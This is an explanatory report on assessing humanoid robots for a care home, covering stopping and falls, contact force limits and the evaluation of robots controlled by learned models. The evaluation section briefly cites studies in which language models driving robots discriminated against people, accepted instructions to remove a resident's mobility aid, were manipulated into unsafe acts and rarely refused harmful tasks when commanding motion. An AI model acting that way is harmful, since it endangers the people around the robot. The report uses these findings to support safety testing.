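Braking harder would shorten the stopping distance, but it can make a walking robot fall. The robot spends part of each step on one foot while its body moves forward over that foot. To stop, it has to put the other foot down far enough ahead to absorb that motion.

The simplest model treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum. To stop, the robot has to put its foot down near the capture point, which is v × √(h/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where v is the forward speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration. For a centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor and a speed of 1 m/s, that is about 30 cm. A robot that froze with its standing foot beneath it would tip over its toes. Halving the speed halves the distance, so walking slowly makes stopping easier and gives people more time to move.

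The shortest possible stop therefore depends on when the command arrives. With both feet on the ground the robot can slow down quickly, but with one foot in the air it has to finish the step first. Ding and colleagues conclude that the separation distance must be calculated for the slower case. They do not break down their twelve trials by phase of the step, so the trials may not include the worst moment for a stop command to arrive.

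### Predicting whether a stop will work

A stoppability monitor estimates, while the robot is working, whether a stop that began now would succeed. If the chance is getting too low, it can trigger the stop early. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, built one for a G1 that takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it and puts it down. Finding the limits on real hardware would have meant many damaging falls and collisions, so they trained the monitor largely through simulation:

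1. They recorded the robot's positions and movements during the task.
2. They started a simulation from selected moments and ran a fixed stopping controller.
3. They labelled a moment safe if the simulated robot reached a stable standing posture without falling, hitting anything or exceeding a joint limit.
4. They trained a neural network to estimate the probability of a safe stop.
5. They took more samples where the network made the largest errors, then trained it again.

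In simulation, the last step reduced the number of training samples needed. The network identified 87.9% of unsafe states after training on about 7,300 samples, while evenly spaced sampling needed about 12,600 to reach 89.2%.

On five runs of the real robot not used in training, the network would have missed 5.9% of unsafe states and raised a false alarm in 30.0% of safe ones. A robot that stops this often may be safe but is not very useful, and each unnecessary stop carries a small risk of a fall.

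Sun and colleagues tested the monitor's predictions against labels from simulated stops, and left connecting it to the robot's controls for future work. Most unsafe cases involved an arm hitting something while the legs stood still, so the results provide little evidence about falls. The monitor's accuracy on unsafe states also dropped from 88.8% to 74.7% when they increased the simulated floor friction, because feet that grip too well can make a braking robot tip over. In a care home with both tiles and carpet, the monitor would need testing on each.

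Sun and colleagues argue that a stricter threshold would let the monitor satisfy Safety Integrity Level (SIL) 2, a grade in a parallel set of standards that covers the same range of hourly failure rates as PL d. At their strictest threshold, the monitor caught 99.38% of unsafe states in simulation but accepted only 62% of safe ones. A success rate above 99% can be enough for SIL 2 in equipment that has to act at most about once a year, but a function in frequent use must have fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If the robot entered one unsafe state an hour and the monitor missed 0.62% of them, it would fail about 0.006 times per hour, roughly 6,000 times the limit.

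A rating would also require failure data for the computer and software that run the monitor. Three of the Siemens engineers who worked on the monitor later co-wrote the study of the test cell, where they describe its output as a probabilistic confidence, not a certifiable guarantee. This more cautious judgement is better than the earlier one.

A monitor also needs a fallback for when the robot can no longer stop safely. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026), the robot either stops upright or goes down with its joints set to resist movement, which slows the fall. It attempts an upright stop only if two learned estimates, the probability that the stop will succeed and how close the robot is to falling, both stay favourable for five consecutive readings, or a tenth of a second.

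In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of about 180,000 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. It was least reliable above 2 to 3 m/s, much faster than a care-home robot needs to walk. In a separate test of the decision rule, the system wrongly approved 31 of 797 stops that ended in failure, or 3.9%. It also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded, nearly 10% of the total, and would have made the robot fall deliberately each time. Those unnecessary falls could injure a resident beside the robot.

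Long and colleagues then ran 150 trials on a real G1, using five movements of increasing difficulty. The robot failed to stop in 5 of 90 trials of the three easiest movements and in 28 of 30 trials of the hardest. The ranking broadly agreed with the simulation. However, the team did not record the robot's posture and inferred falls from the same estimates they were testing, so the trials only partly check those estimates.

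### Ways around the gap

The most common workaround is to keep people away from the robot. OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO* reports that, according to Peggy Johnson of Agility Robotics, all humanoids currently have to operate inside a work cell. That describes industrial sites better than homes. A fence or light curtain makes a fall less dangerous because nobody should be within reach, and established methods can rate the equipment that detects anyone who enters. But confining the robot to a cell gives up much of the benefit of a robot that can walk anywhere.

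Agility Robotics' experience shows that moving safety equipment onto the robot helps only in part. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes how its Digit humanoid at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility added an external safety controller, but Digit would fall if it lost contact with the controller. The company then put a safety PLC on the robot and added a category 1 stop, but every Digit it has deployed still works behind physical barriers.

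A robot with a broad wheeled base avoids most of the problem because contactors can cut its power, as in any other machine. An assessor would still have to check that it cannot tip over when it brakes with its arms raised or a heavy load on board. Stairs are its main drawback, but linen and meals usually travel along level corridors and in lifts. Unless the care home has a task that requires legs, a wheeled robot is easier to justify today.

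Sitting or crouching is a compromise for robots that need legs. The robot uses power to lower itself into a posture it can hold without power, and the power can then go off, as in a category 1 stop. The robot depends on its balance controller until it reaches that posture, so this does not help if the controller has failed. Synapticon's *Innovation Submission*, an industry award entry, offers "Safe Active Damping" as a response to sudden loss of power. The entry claims PL e but describes the product as "aligned with" ISO 13849, which is weaker than a certificate for a particular robot.

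Safety-rated onboard computers could make a robot's decision to stop much more dependable, but the legs would still have to carry it out. Agility plans to run human detection for its next Digit on NVIDIA's IGX Thor, a computer that forms part of a safety platform for robots. NVIDIA (2026) offers an inspection laboratory to help partners prepare for third-party certification, so the certification itself is still to come.

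### What existing certificates cover

No maker appears to have published a certificate that rates a walking robot's whole stopping sequence, from detecting a person to standing or sitting safely. Several claims are similar enough to be mistaken for such a certificate.

Digit has the best-documented safety equipment. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists a category 1 stop and a safety PLC whose safety functions meet PL d. That rating does not show that the walking software that stops the robot is equally reliable.

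Digit has also passed a field evaluation by a laboratory that the American workplace safety regulator, OSHA, recognizes. According to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, such evaluations cover mechanical, electric shock and interaction hazards at a customer's site. Agility concedes that they are site-specific. A pass in one warehouse therefore would not carry over to another warehouse or to a care home. Agility's account also gives no rating for the stop.

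The strongest claim for a humanoid comes from AiMOGA Robotics, a unit of the Chinese carmaker Chery. The company says the testing organization TÜV Rheinland certified its Mornine robot under European machinery rules, covering mechanical, electrical and functional safety (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). The reported description mentions neither a stop function nor a Performance Level, so a buyer would need to read the certificate to learn whether TÜV Rheinland examined what happens when the robot loses power or balance.

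Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a robot that can work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). If someone comes too near, a separate safety controller makes it stop, move around the person or sit down. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that Agility expects the robot to carry the CE mark, required for sale in the European Union, and plans to give the first customers access in the first half of 2027. At 129 kg, it is more than twice as heavy as the care-home robot, so an assessor should ask for test results for stops at every phase of the step, and for a rating that includes the legs.

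## Limiting harm from contact and falls

Even a robot that stops reliably will sometimes touch someone. A resident may walk into it, or reach for the tray while its arm is moving. The care home therefore needs to know how hard a contact can be before it hurts, and how much worse a fall would be.

### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting, an approach from industrial robotics, lets a robot touch people as long as the force and pressure stay below set limits. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 repeats the 2016 limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged.

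The limits depend on the part of the body and on the kind of contact:

- Quasi-static contact is slow or sustained, as when an arm presses a hand against a door frame.
- Transient contact is a blow lasting less than half a second. Its limits are at least twice as high, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one.

A single collision can include both, since an arm may strike someone and then keep pushing. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022), which tested four commercial robots, calls the definitions deficient and inconsistent. One assessor could therefore apply a limit twice as high as another's to the same contact.

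The limits are meant to prevent pain as well as injury. The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study that pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The force limits for blunt contact have a weaker basis. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes them as preliminary estimates from a literature survey.

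Behrens and colleagues measured pain thresholds in 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. They struck each volunteer with a pendulum, slightly faster each time, and pinched them with a hand-cranked device, gradually harder, until the contact became slightly painful. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense up in anticipation. Women and men had different pain thresholds in some regions, so a single limit does not protect everyone equally. The team's statistical model lets a standards committee choose what percentage of a mixed workforce a limit should protect.

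### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot can control its speed before a collision more easily than the force during one. ISO/TS 15066 converts force into speed by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue. When the spring is most compressed, both masses are moving at the same speed, and the energy missing from their motion is in the spring. This gives three formulas:

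- E = F²/2k, the energy the tissue can absorb before the force reaches its limit
- v = F/√(μk), the highest allowed speed at impact
- 1/μ = 1/m(human) + 1/m(robot), which defines the reduced mass μ

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and the two masses are those that effectively take part in the collision.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values, which for the chest are a quasi-static limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg. The limit doubles to 280 N for a transient contact. The allowed energy is then 280²/(2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 J, which is the energy of a 1 kg bag of sugar after a 16 cm fall.

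The table applies the same calculation to other parts of the body. It compares being hit by the robot's arm, with an effective mass of 5 kg, to being walked into by the whole 60 kg robot.

| Body part | Transient limit | Allowed energy | Allowed speed, 5 kg arm | Allowed speed, 60 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | 1.6 J | 0.84 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 2.4 J | 1.04 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
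| Hand and fingers | 280 N | 0.5 J | 1.40 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
| Lower leg | 260 N | 0.6 J | 0.49 m/s | 0.18 m/s |

The high speeds allowed for contact with the hand assume that the hand is free to move away. For a trapped body part, Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the human mass as infinite. Doing this and applying the quasi-static limit of 140 N lowers the allowed speed of the 5 kg arm from 1.40 to 0.23 m/s. A robot reaching past a door frame should use the lower speed because it could trap a person's hand against the frame.

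The robot's effective mass is also uncertain. The specification estimates it as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts, which suits an arm bolted to a bench. All of a walking robot moves, so without a payload the rule gives an effective mass of 30 kg and a speed limit of 0.43 m/s for contact with the chest. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the rule was often too cautious but missed dangerous effects in some arm positions.

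These speeds are also relative, so a visitor who walks into a stationary robot at 1 m/s exceeds the chest limit. The care home can make its robot slow down near people, but only a softer surface would help in that case.

### When contact causes injury

Crash tests are one way to check the pain limits. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a wheeled robot into dummies of a small child and an average man. The robot weighed 133 kg with a dummy passenger and 60 kg without one, the same as the care-home robot.

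At 3.1 m/s, the estimated chance of serious injury to the child's chest was 32% for the 60 kg version and 51% for the heavier version. The tests showed no significant risk of serious chest injury at 1.5 m/s or below. The pain limit for a 60 kg robot is about a quarter of 1.5 m/s, so staying within it leaves a substantial margin against serious chest injury.

The margin is less reassuring for legs. At 1.0 m/s, a slow walking pace, the heavier robot had an estimated 7.7% chance of breaking the adult's shin. Paez-Granados and Billard put the fracture risk for people over 70 at 1.68 times the baseline for men and 1.89 times for women. Multiplying 7.7% by these factors gives about 13% for older men and 15% for older women.

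The dummies also hit their heads on the floor after the collision. In seven of 14 child trials and one of three adult trials, the fall would have caused a serious head injury. Force limits do not account for injuries from falls. A push of 100 N for 0.3 seconds is well within the chest limit, yet it could set a 60 kg resident moving backwards at 0.5 m/s. A healthy worker would take a step back, but a resident with a walking frame might fall.

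### The energy of a falling robot

A 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.7 m releases 60 × 9.81 × 0.7, or about 410 J. That is about 260 times the 1.6 J allowed for the chest, a limit that a drop of only 3 mm would exceed. Halving the robot's weight would still leave the energy at about 130 times the limit, so lighter construction alone cannot solve the problem.

The 410 J is an upper bound on the energy that reaches a person. The floor and the robot's joints absorb some of it, and the robot may strike a standing person before it has fallen fully. A person who is free to move also absorbs only part of the energy. In the two-mass model, a 60 kg robot hitting a 40 kg chest puts 40% of its energy into compressing the chest, which would be about 165 J, still more than 100 times the allowance.

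The ratio shows that a fall is far outside the limits, but it does not predict how badly someone would be hurt. The model describes a single collision with no outside forces, whereas gravity keeps pulling a falling robot down. It also treats tissue as a simple spring, which is reasonable near the onset of pain but not when bones break.

The robot may then remain on top of the person. It weighs about 590 N, and a quarter of that weight on the chest would exceed the quasi-static limit. Care home staff would need a way to lift the robot off quickly when it has no power.

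There is little evidence on injuries from falling robots. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 126 events involving people and humanoids into 12 types. The most common type, with 18 events, was a fall onto a person. The hazard therefore deserves attention, but these counts don't give its rate per hour of operation. The 60 kg robot in the crash tests carried about 290 J at 3.1 m/s, roughly 70% of the energy of the fall, but it rolled into a dummy that could move away. Dropping a humanoid onto a dummy would be a more direct test, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

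### Predicting and softening a fall

Most research on falling aims to save the robot from expensive damage. The best-documented system is *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A small neural network monitors the robot's posture and joints. When it predicts an unavoidable fall, on average 0.41 seconds before impact, a second network takes over and turns the robot so its sturdier parts land first.

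In more than 5,000 simulated falls of a Unitree G1, this reduced the average peak contact force from 4,036 N, with the walking controller left running, to 1,279 N. On the real robot, the measured impulse (force added up over time) was 22% lower than when the joints simply resisted movement. A force of 1,279 N is still more than four times the transient limit for the chest, though it acts on the floor rather than a person.

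SafeFall would need several changes before it could protect residents:

- Its training penalizes impacts on the head and hands at least 1,000 times as heavily as impacts elsewhere. The robot therefore prefers to land on its torso, thighs and elbows, whoever is underneath.
- It has no information about where people are. A visitor walking at 1 m/s covers only 41 cm in 0.41 seconds, too little to get clear of a robot 1.6 m tall.
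- It wrongly predicts a fall in 0.06% of stable readings. At 50 readings a second, that would mean about 100 false readings an hour. Ordinary walking may produce fewer than the disturbed walking in the simulation, and there were none in controlled pushes of the real robot, but a care home would need results from many hours of normal use.
- It works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground.

Other teams have worked on parts of this problem. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) adds vision so that the robot can adapt its fall to the terrain. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) lets designers choose which parts to protect and what pose the robot should end in. In its tests, one real robot was knocked over into ten different poses without noticeable damage. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also measures the kinetic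 energy of each moving part, because fast-moving parts could be damaged on impact. The same measure could help protect bystanders. A controller for the care home would also have to steer the fall away from people, even if that destroyed the robot's cameras.

All these methods need power. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several approaches and found the highest accelerations and joint forces when the robot's joints had no torque, as after a power loss.

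Padding still works without power. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered a 42 kg humanoid with a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. Several of the researchers work for the robot's maker. The robot broke after one or two hard falls without the padding but survived more than 30 with it.

The padding also reduced the load on the surroundings. The highest pressure on the floor fell from 122.8 to 71.6 MPa, and the highest pressure on a punching bag struck by the robot's arm fell from 19.4 to 8.0 MPa. For comparison, the 280 N figure for the chest is 2.8 MPa when spread over 1 cm². Padding is worth requiring because it helps in every collision, including those the robot does not cause, but these results do not show that the padded robot can fall on someone safely.

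### Testing balance with pushes and trips

Preventing the fall is better than softening it, so an assessor needs to know what disturbances the robot can withstand. Sipes (2026), in *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, points to a technical report, TR R15.108, that examines the challenges of two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. For actual test values, research on falling is a useful starting point. Meng and colleagues simulated six causes of falls that they had identified in hardware experiments:

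| Cause | Simulated disturbance | Possible cause in a care home |
|---|---|---|
| Push | Sudden change in speed of up to 2 m/s forwards or backwards, or 1 m/s sideways | A resident grabs or bumps the robot |
| Slip | The standing foot suddenly moves at 1 m/s | Spilled soup |
| Trip | Unfamiliar ground and obstacles up to 15 cm high | The leg of a walking frame |
| Delay | Up to 200 ms between sensing and acting | An overloaded computer |
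| Sensor error | Noise 2 to 10 times the training level | A faulty tilt sensor |
| Wrong body model | Centre of mass shifted by 10 cm, joints much stiffer or looser than expected | A lopsided load of linen |

They also pushed the real robot from several directions, made it step off a 30 cm platform and tripped it with a rope at 3 m/s. Wang and colleagues used a different mix of pushes, slips, obstacles and power cuts. Both sets of tests are reasonable for research, but a buyer can't use them to compare two robots.

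A common test would have to fix the strength, height and direction of the push, the phase of the step, the floor and the load. Strength is easy to specify as an impulse. Changing the speed of a 60 kg robot by 1 m/s takes 60 N·s, which a weighted pendulum could deliver consistently. Makers should report how many trials the robot passed and the push strength at which it began to fall, because a pass alone doesn't show how close the robot came to failing.

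### People and loads outside the limits

The contact limits come from a standard for industrial robots, so an assessor who uses them for the care home has to justify applying them to its residents.

The volunteers in pain studies are a poor match for those residents. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 Korean men, and *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 healthy men. Park and colleagues also assume that pain begins before even mild injury. This assumption may not hold for someone with brittle bones, fragile skin or reduced sensation.

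There is also no reliable way to scale the limits down for frail people. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) cites research in which injury estimates based on the bodies of older adults had much wider margins of error than those based on young adults. Until better data exist, the home should treat the industrial limits as maximums and set lower speeds.

Visiting children are at risk partly because their heads can be level with a robot's hands. Paez-Granados and Billard's model predicts that a robot hitting the head of a child under 18 kg could cause a concussion at only 0.15 m/s. The robot should therefore stop its arms, rather than just slow them, when a child is within reach.

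A resident lying on the floor cannot move away from a blow. If the resident's chest is treated as trapped, the allowed speed for a 60 kg robot drops from 0.36 to 0.11 m/s. The robot could also trip over the resident. It should therefore keep its distance and call staff.

The object a robot carries can matter as much as how the robot moves. Zanella and colleagues note that the allowed speed is proportional to the contact area. Reducing that area from 1 cm² to 0.1 cm², as carrying a fork might, would cut the 5 kg arm's allowed speed for contact with the chest from 0.84 to about 0.08 m/s. Assessment under the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 accordingly covers the application and not just the robot, so an arm that is acceptable for handling towels may not be acceptable for handling cutlery.

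Force limits do not protect against burns, since spilled soup can scald someone the robot never touches, and an abrupt stop may cause the spill. The simplest precautions are to carry cutlery in a closed box and soup in a sealed container, cool enough not to scald anyone if the container fails.

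## Testing a robot controlled by a learned model

An assessor has to test what the robot decides to do as well as how it moves, because a robot can harm residents while staying within its limits on force and speed. Suppose the care-home robot hands a cup of tablets meant for one resident to her neighbour. Even if every component works and the robot grips the cup properly, walks slowly and touches nobody, its decision can harm the neighbour.

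Because a VLA learns its behaviour, a tester has no complete specification to test against. The maker can write some rules, such as never handing over medicine, but cannot list every scene and request to which they apply. Even a crude list of 50 common requests in 20 rooms, with ten kinds of lighting and ten arrangements of people, has 100,000 combinations. Testing each for one minute would take nearly 1,700 hours, without covering the many ways residents can word each request.

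Eide and Holt (2026), whose company is promoting its own certification scheme, describe in *ARC* an open-ended request that a care-home robot might hear: "Give me my insulin." They argue that the robot should decline, alert the nursing staff and record the exchange, all without upsetting the resident. A tester has to measure both completed tasks and refusals, because a robot that did this would score poorly on a test of completed tasks alone, while one that never does anything would score well on a test that counts only refusals.

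Long tasks give the robot more chances to go wrong. The planner in Gemini Robotics 2 handles tasks with hundreds of decisions. If a task had 300 decisions, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being safe, about one task in four would include at least one unsafe decision. In practice the decisions are not independent, because an early mistake can affect later steps.

### Tests with text, images and video

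The simplest way to test a model's judgement is to describe a situation and see how it responds, without a robot. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2025) did this with language models that are now several generations old. Models labelled people untrustworthy because of their ethnicity or disability, and accepted instructions to take away a person's mobility aid, which could leave a care home resident unable to stand. The results no longer describe current models, but the questions are still relevant, and most newer tests of physical safety leave out discrimination.

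Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series is the best-known set of such tests. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the first version compares a model's decisions with written rules for robots and reports the share that comply. Some parts are small, including one with 50 examples that pair altered photographs with instructions, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. A model that answered all 50 correctly could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%, at 95% confidence.

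Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced a second version, ASIMOV-2.0. They used AI models to turn injury reports from American hospitals, and typical physical limits of robots, into test scenarios. Human raters supplied the correct answers. One report describes a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The test has three parts:

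- **Injury** has 319 scenarios in text. The model identifies the likely injury and its severity, then judges whether a proposed action would make things better or worse. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average. The top scores were only 74% for the effect of an action and 66% for the severity of the risk that remained after it.
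- **Video** has 287 computer-generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds. Among other things, the model picks the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average, and came within half a second in 56% of clips.
- **Constraints** has 164 pairs of an image and a rule about the robot, such as a 20 kg lifting limit. The model points to the objects it may handle. Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

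The most worrying result for the care home is the gap between recognizing a danger and judging an action. A model may identify tablets as a poisoning risk and still misjudge the effect of handing them over. Scores were also lower for video than for text, by 40% for GPT-5, and a robot has to work from video. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on the robot itself, generally did worse than large ones.

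The constraints test measures whether a model follows rules when pointing at objects in a picture. This is quite different from declining a request, though Eide and Holt treat the test's violation rates as evidence that models would mishandle the insulin request. The best score, 38.6%, also has a sampling uncertainty of about seven percentage points either way. Jindal and colleagues later trained a robotics model on 200 more pairs, and it broke the rules less often than any of the major models. They made the training pairs by the same method as the test, so part of the improvement may be specific to that kind of image.

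### The Gemini Robotics 2 evaluations

Google DeepMind published much higher scores in July 2026 for Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner that gives instructions to the VLA. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes one test of whether a model keeps to physical constraints and another of whether it detects people nearby. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), an article for a software vendor, reproduces the scores from the company's chart.

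| Model | Safety instruction following | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6 did worse on both tests than two general-purpose models, even though Google DeepMind offered it specifically for robotics and it was only about four months old. A buyer therefore cannot infer much about safety from the label "robotics model".

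The score of 93.0% would be low for a protective system. If the care-home robot met people at close range 100 times a day, the same error rate would mean seven misjudged encounters a day. According to Utomo, the streaming service for ER 2 accepts only one image per second. A visitor walking at 1 m/s could cover the whole metre between two images. The planner could use this ability to choose a route around people, but a faster system would have to trigger the emergency stop.

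Google DeepMind also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which comes closer to testing for the insulin problem. Parada says it measures whether the planner refuses to send unsafe commands to other software or follow unsafe commands from it, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. These are the right things to measure for a care home, but the launch announcements give no scores for the test.

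### Tests with simulated and physical robots

A model that gives the right answer in words may act differently when it controls a robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a comparison of seven leading models in simulation. The models refused 73% of harmful requests in text, but 25% when they wrote programs for the robot and 18–19% when they commanded the position of its hand or the angles of its joints. An assessor should therefore test the model in the form in which it will control the robot. People can also manipulate such robots into unsafe acts, so good results with ordinary requests are not enough.

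Simulation also lets testers score safety separately from success. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks the recorded movements from existing robot tests against eight kinds of safety rule. For each rule that applies, it calculates a number that is positive if the robot stayed within the limit and negative if it did not. A run counts as safe only if the lowest number is at least zero, so holding a cup steadily cannot offset hitting a shelf. If the robot hits the shelf but still delivers the cup, the run is an "unsafe success".

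The scenes in *SafeVLA-Bench* contain no people, and its rules would need further work to cover burns or spilled liquid. These are among the care home's main concerns. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has a broader list of 13 categories, covering physical interaction, instructions and perception. It also evaluates the whole movement, because a robot can finish in an acceptable position after doing something dangerous on the way.

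Physical tests are harder to run. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes one evaluation in which evaluators stopped trials on a real robot after the model's unsafe actions damaged the hardware. Results can also differ from those in simulation. In *LEASH* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks involving people in simulation, but models behaved more cautiously when they controlled a physical robot near people. Still, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon had no safe successes in two physical scenes with people.

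*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) uses a setup closer to the care home's, with a physical Unitree G1, spoken instructions, a boundary marked on the floor and a camera that measures how close people are. It tests four language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are small and no longer recent. The care home would want the same test run with the planner its own robot uses.

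Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear. They do not say how many times they tried this, so the result shows that the planner can stop the robot, but not how often it fails to. Google DeepMind did publish success rates for physical tasks. According to Utomo, the humanoid Apollo 2 picked objects up from a shelf in 76.3% of trials and from the floor in 45.7%. These figures don't separate harmless failures, such as closing the hand on empty air, from dangerous ones, such as dropping a hot drink on someone's foot.

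### How many hours without a failure

Long periods of physical operation could in principle show how often a robot does something dangerous. The amount needed follows from a short calculation. If dangerous failures happen at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, this probability has to fall to 5%:

T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

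For the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, this gives the 3 million hours mentioned earlier. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take 1.5 years to reach it, and a single care-home robot working 16 hours a day would take more than 500 years. The Performance Levels are a useful yardstick for how rare a dangerous act should be, although they do not cover foolish decisions.

Any failures along the way lengthen the test:

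| Dangerous failures seen | Hours to show a rate below 10⁻⁶ | Time for 1,000 robots | Time to show a rate below 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 1.5 years | 15 years |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 2.4 years | 24 years |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 3.1 years | 31 years |

The calculation also assumes that the robots work in places like the care home and that somebody notices every dangerous act. A fall is hard to miss, but staff might never learn that a resident took the wrong tablet.

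Shorter trials can reveal common problems, but they support only weak claims. Eide and Holt suggest requiring at least 400 supervised hours at a site, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, before a robot is given more autonomy. That allows one intervention in 400 hours. Even 400 hours without an intervention would show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the threshold. Showing that the robot meets the threshold would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention. Eide and Holt acknowledge that their proposed values have not been empirically validated.

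### When the model changes

Hours of operation are evidence only about the version of the model that was running at the time. Retraining can alter a neural network's behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update, and a version that is better on average can be worse in a rare case. An engineer who replaces a relay can usually say which functions depend on it, but it is much harder to say which of a VLA's behaviours an update has left unchanged.

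Frequent updates may keep a fleet from ever collecting enough evidence about any one version of its model. If 1,000 robots received a new model every three months, the fleet would run each version for about 500,000 hours in total. Even with no dangerous failures, those hours would only show that the dangerous failure rate is below about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is six times the PL d limit.

Some models change almost that fast. Utomo reports that ER 1.6 came out in April 2026 and that Google scheduled its shutdown for 31 August. A care home whose robot depended on this planner could not have kept the tested version. New versions are also easy to make. According to Parada, Google DeepMind's on-device VLA can adapt to a different two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

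The hours from before the update are still good evidence about the motors and batteries, and perhaps about parts of the model's behaviour. An assessor could count each old hour as a fraction of a new one. At one tenth, 3 million old hours would count as 300,000 new ones. But the right fraction depends on how much the update changed, and is difficult to justify.

### Simulation, stress tests and near misses

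Simulation can fill part of the gap because it is fast and nobody gets hurt. A tester can run the old and new models through the same 10,000 scenes overnight and look at every scene where the new one did worse. Simulation is less suitable for estimating a failure rate. Three million simulated hours without a failure would show that failures are rare in the simulator, which contains only the people, floors and mistakes that somebody thought to include. Testers can also use a learned video model to predict the results of a robot's actions, but then they have to check that model too.

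No simple correction converts simulated results into real ones. Utomo's figures for how well ER 2 directs another system are 42.9% with a simulated VLA and 60.0% with a real one, so this simulation was harder than reality. A tester has to run some scenes both in simulation and in reality and measure the difference.

Stress tests focus on rare, dangerous situations. For example, if residents ask the robot for medicine once every 100 hours, it must get fewer than one request in 10,000 wrong to keep wrong handovers below 10⁻⁶ per hour. Showing this takes about 30,000 correct responses in a row. At one minute each, the tests would take 500 hours, while waiting for that many requests to occur in normal use would take 3 million hours. The result holds only if the test requests are as varied as real ones, and it applies only to requests for medicine.

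By the same calculation, the ASIMOV sets are too small for this purpose. A perfect score on all 319 injury scenarios would show only that the error rate is below about 1%, and the medicine example requires a limit nearly 100 times lower.

Near misses are events that could easily have caused harm, such as a light bump or staff having to stop a robot by hand. They happen more often than injuries, so they give an earlier warning. For example, a fleet might have 50 near misses in 50,000 hours with the old model and 80 in the same time with the new one. If the models were equally safe, a difference that large would occur only about 1% of the time. The 1,000 robots would run for 50,000 hours in about nine days.

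Estimating an injury rate from near misses requires knowing the ratio of injuries to near misses, and a new model can change that ratio. For example, the updated robot might bump into people less often but sometimes hand out medicine. It would then have fewer near misses and could still do more harm.

### Using a score in an approval decision

A low benchmark score is a good reason to reject a robot for a task. ER 1.6 followed safety instructions in only 47.2% of cases, so an assessor would not need a field trial to rule out relying on it to follow them. Scores also help to compare two versions on the same test and find weaknesses that need separate protection. In ASIMOV-2.0, for example, the best models had particular trouble with rules about the shape and type of the robot's gripper, and a maker could enforce those rules in ordinary software.

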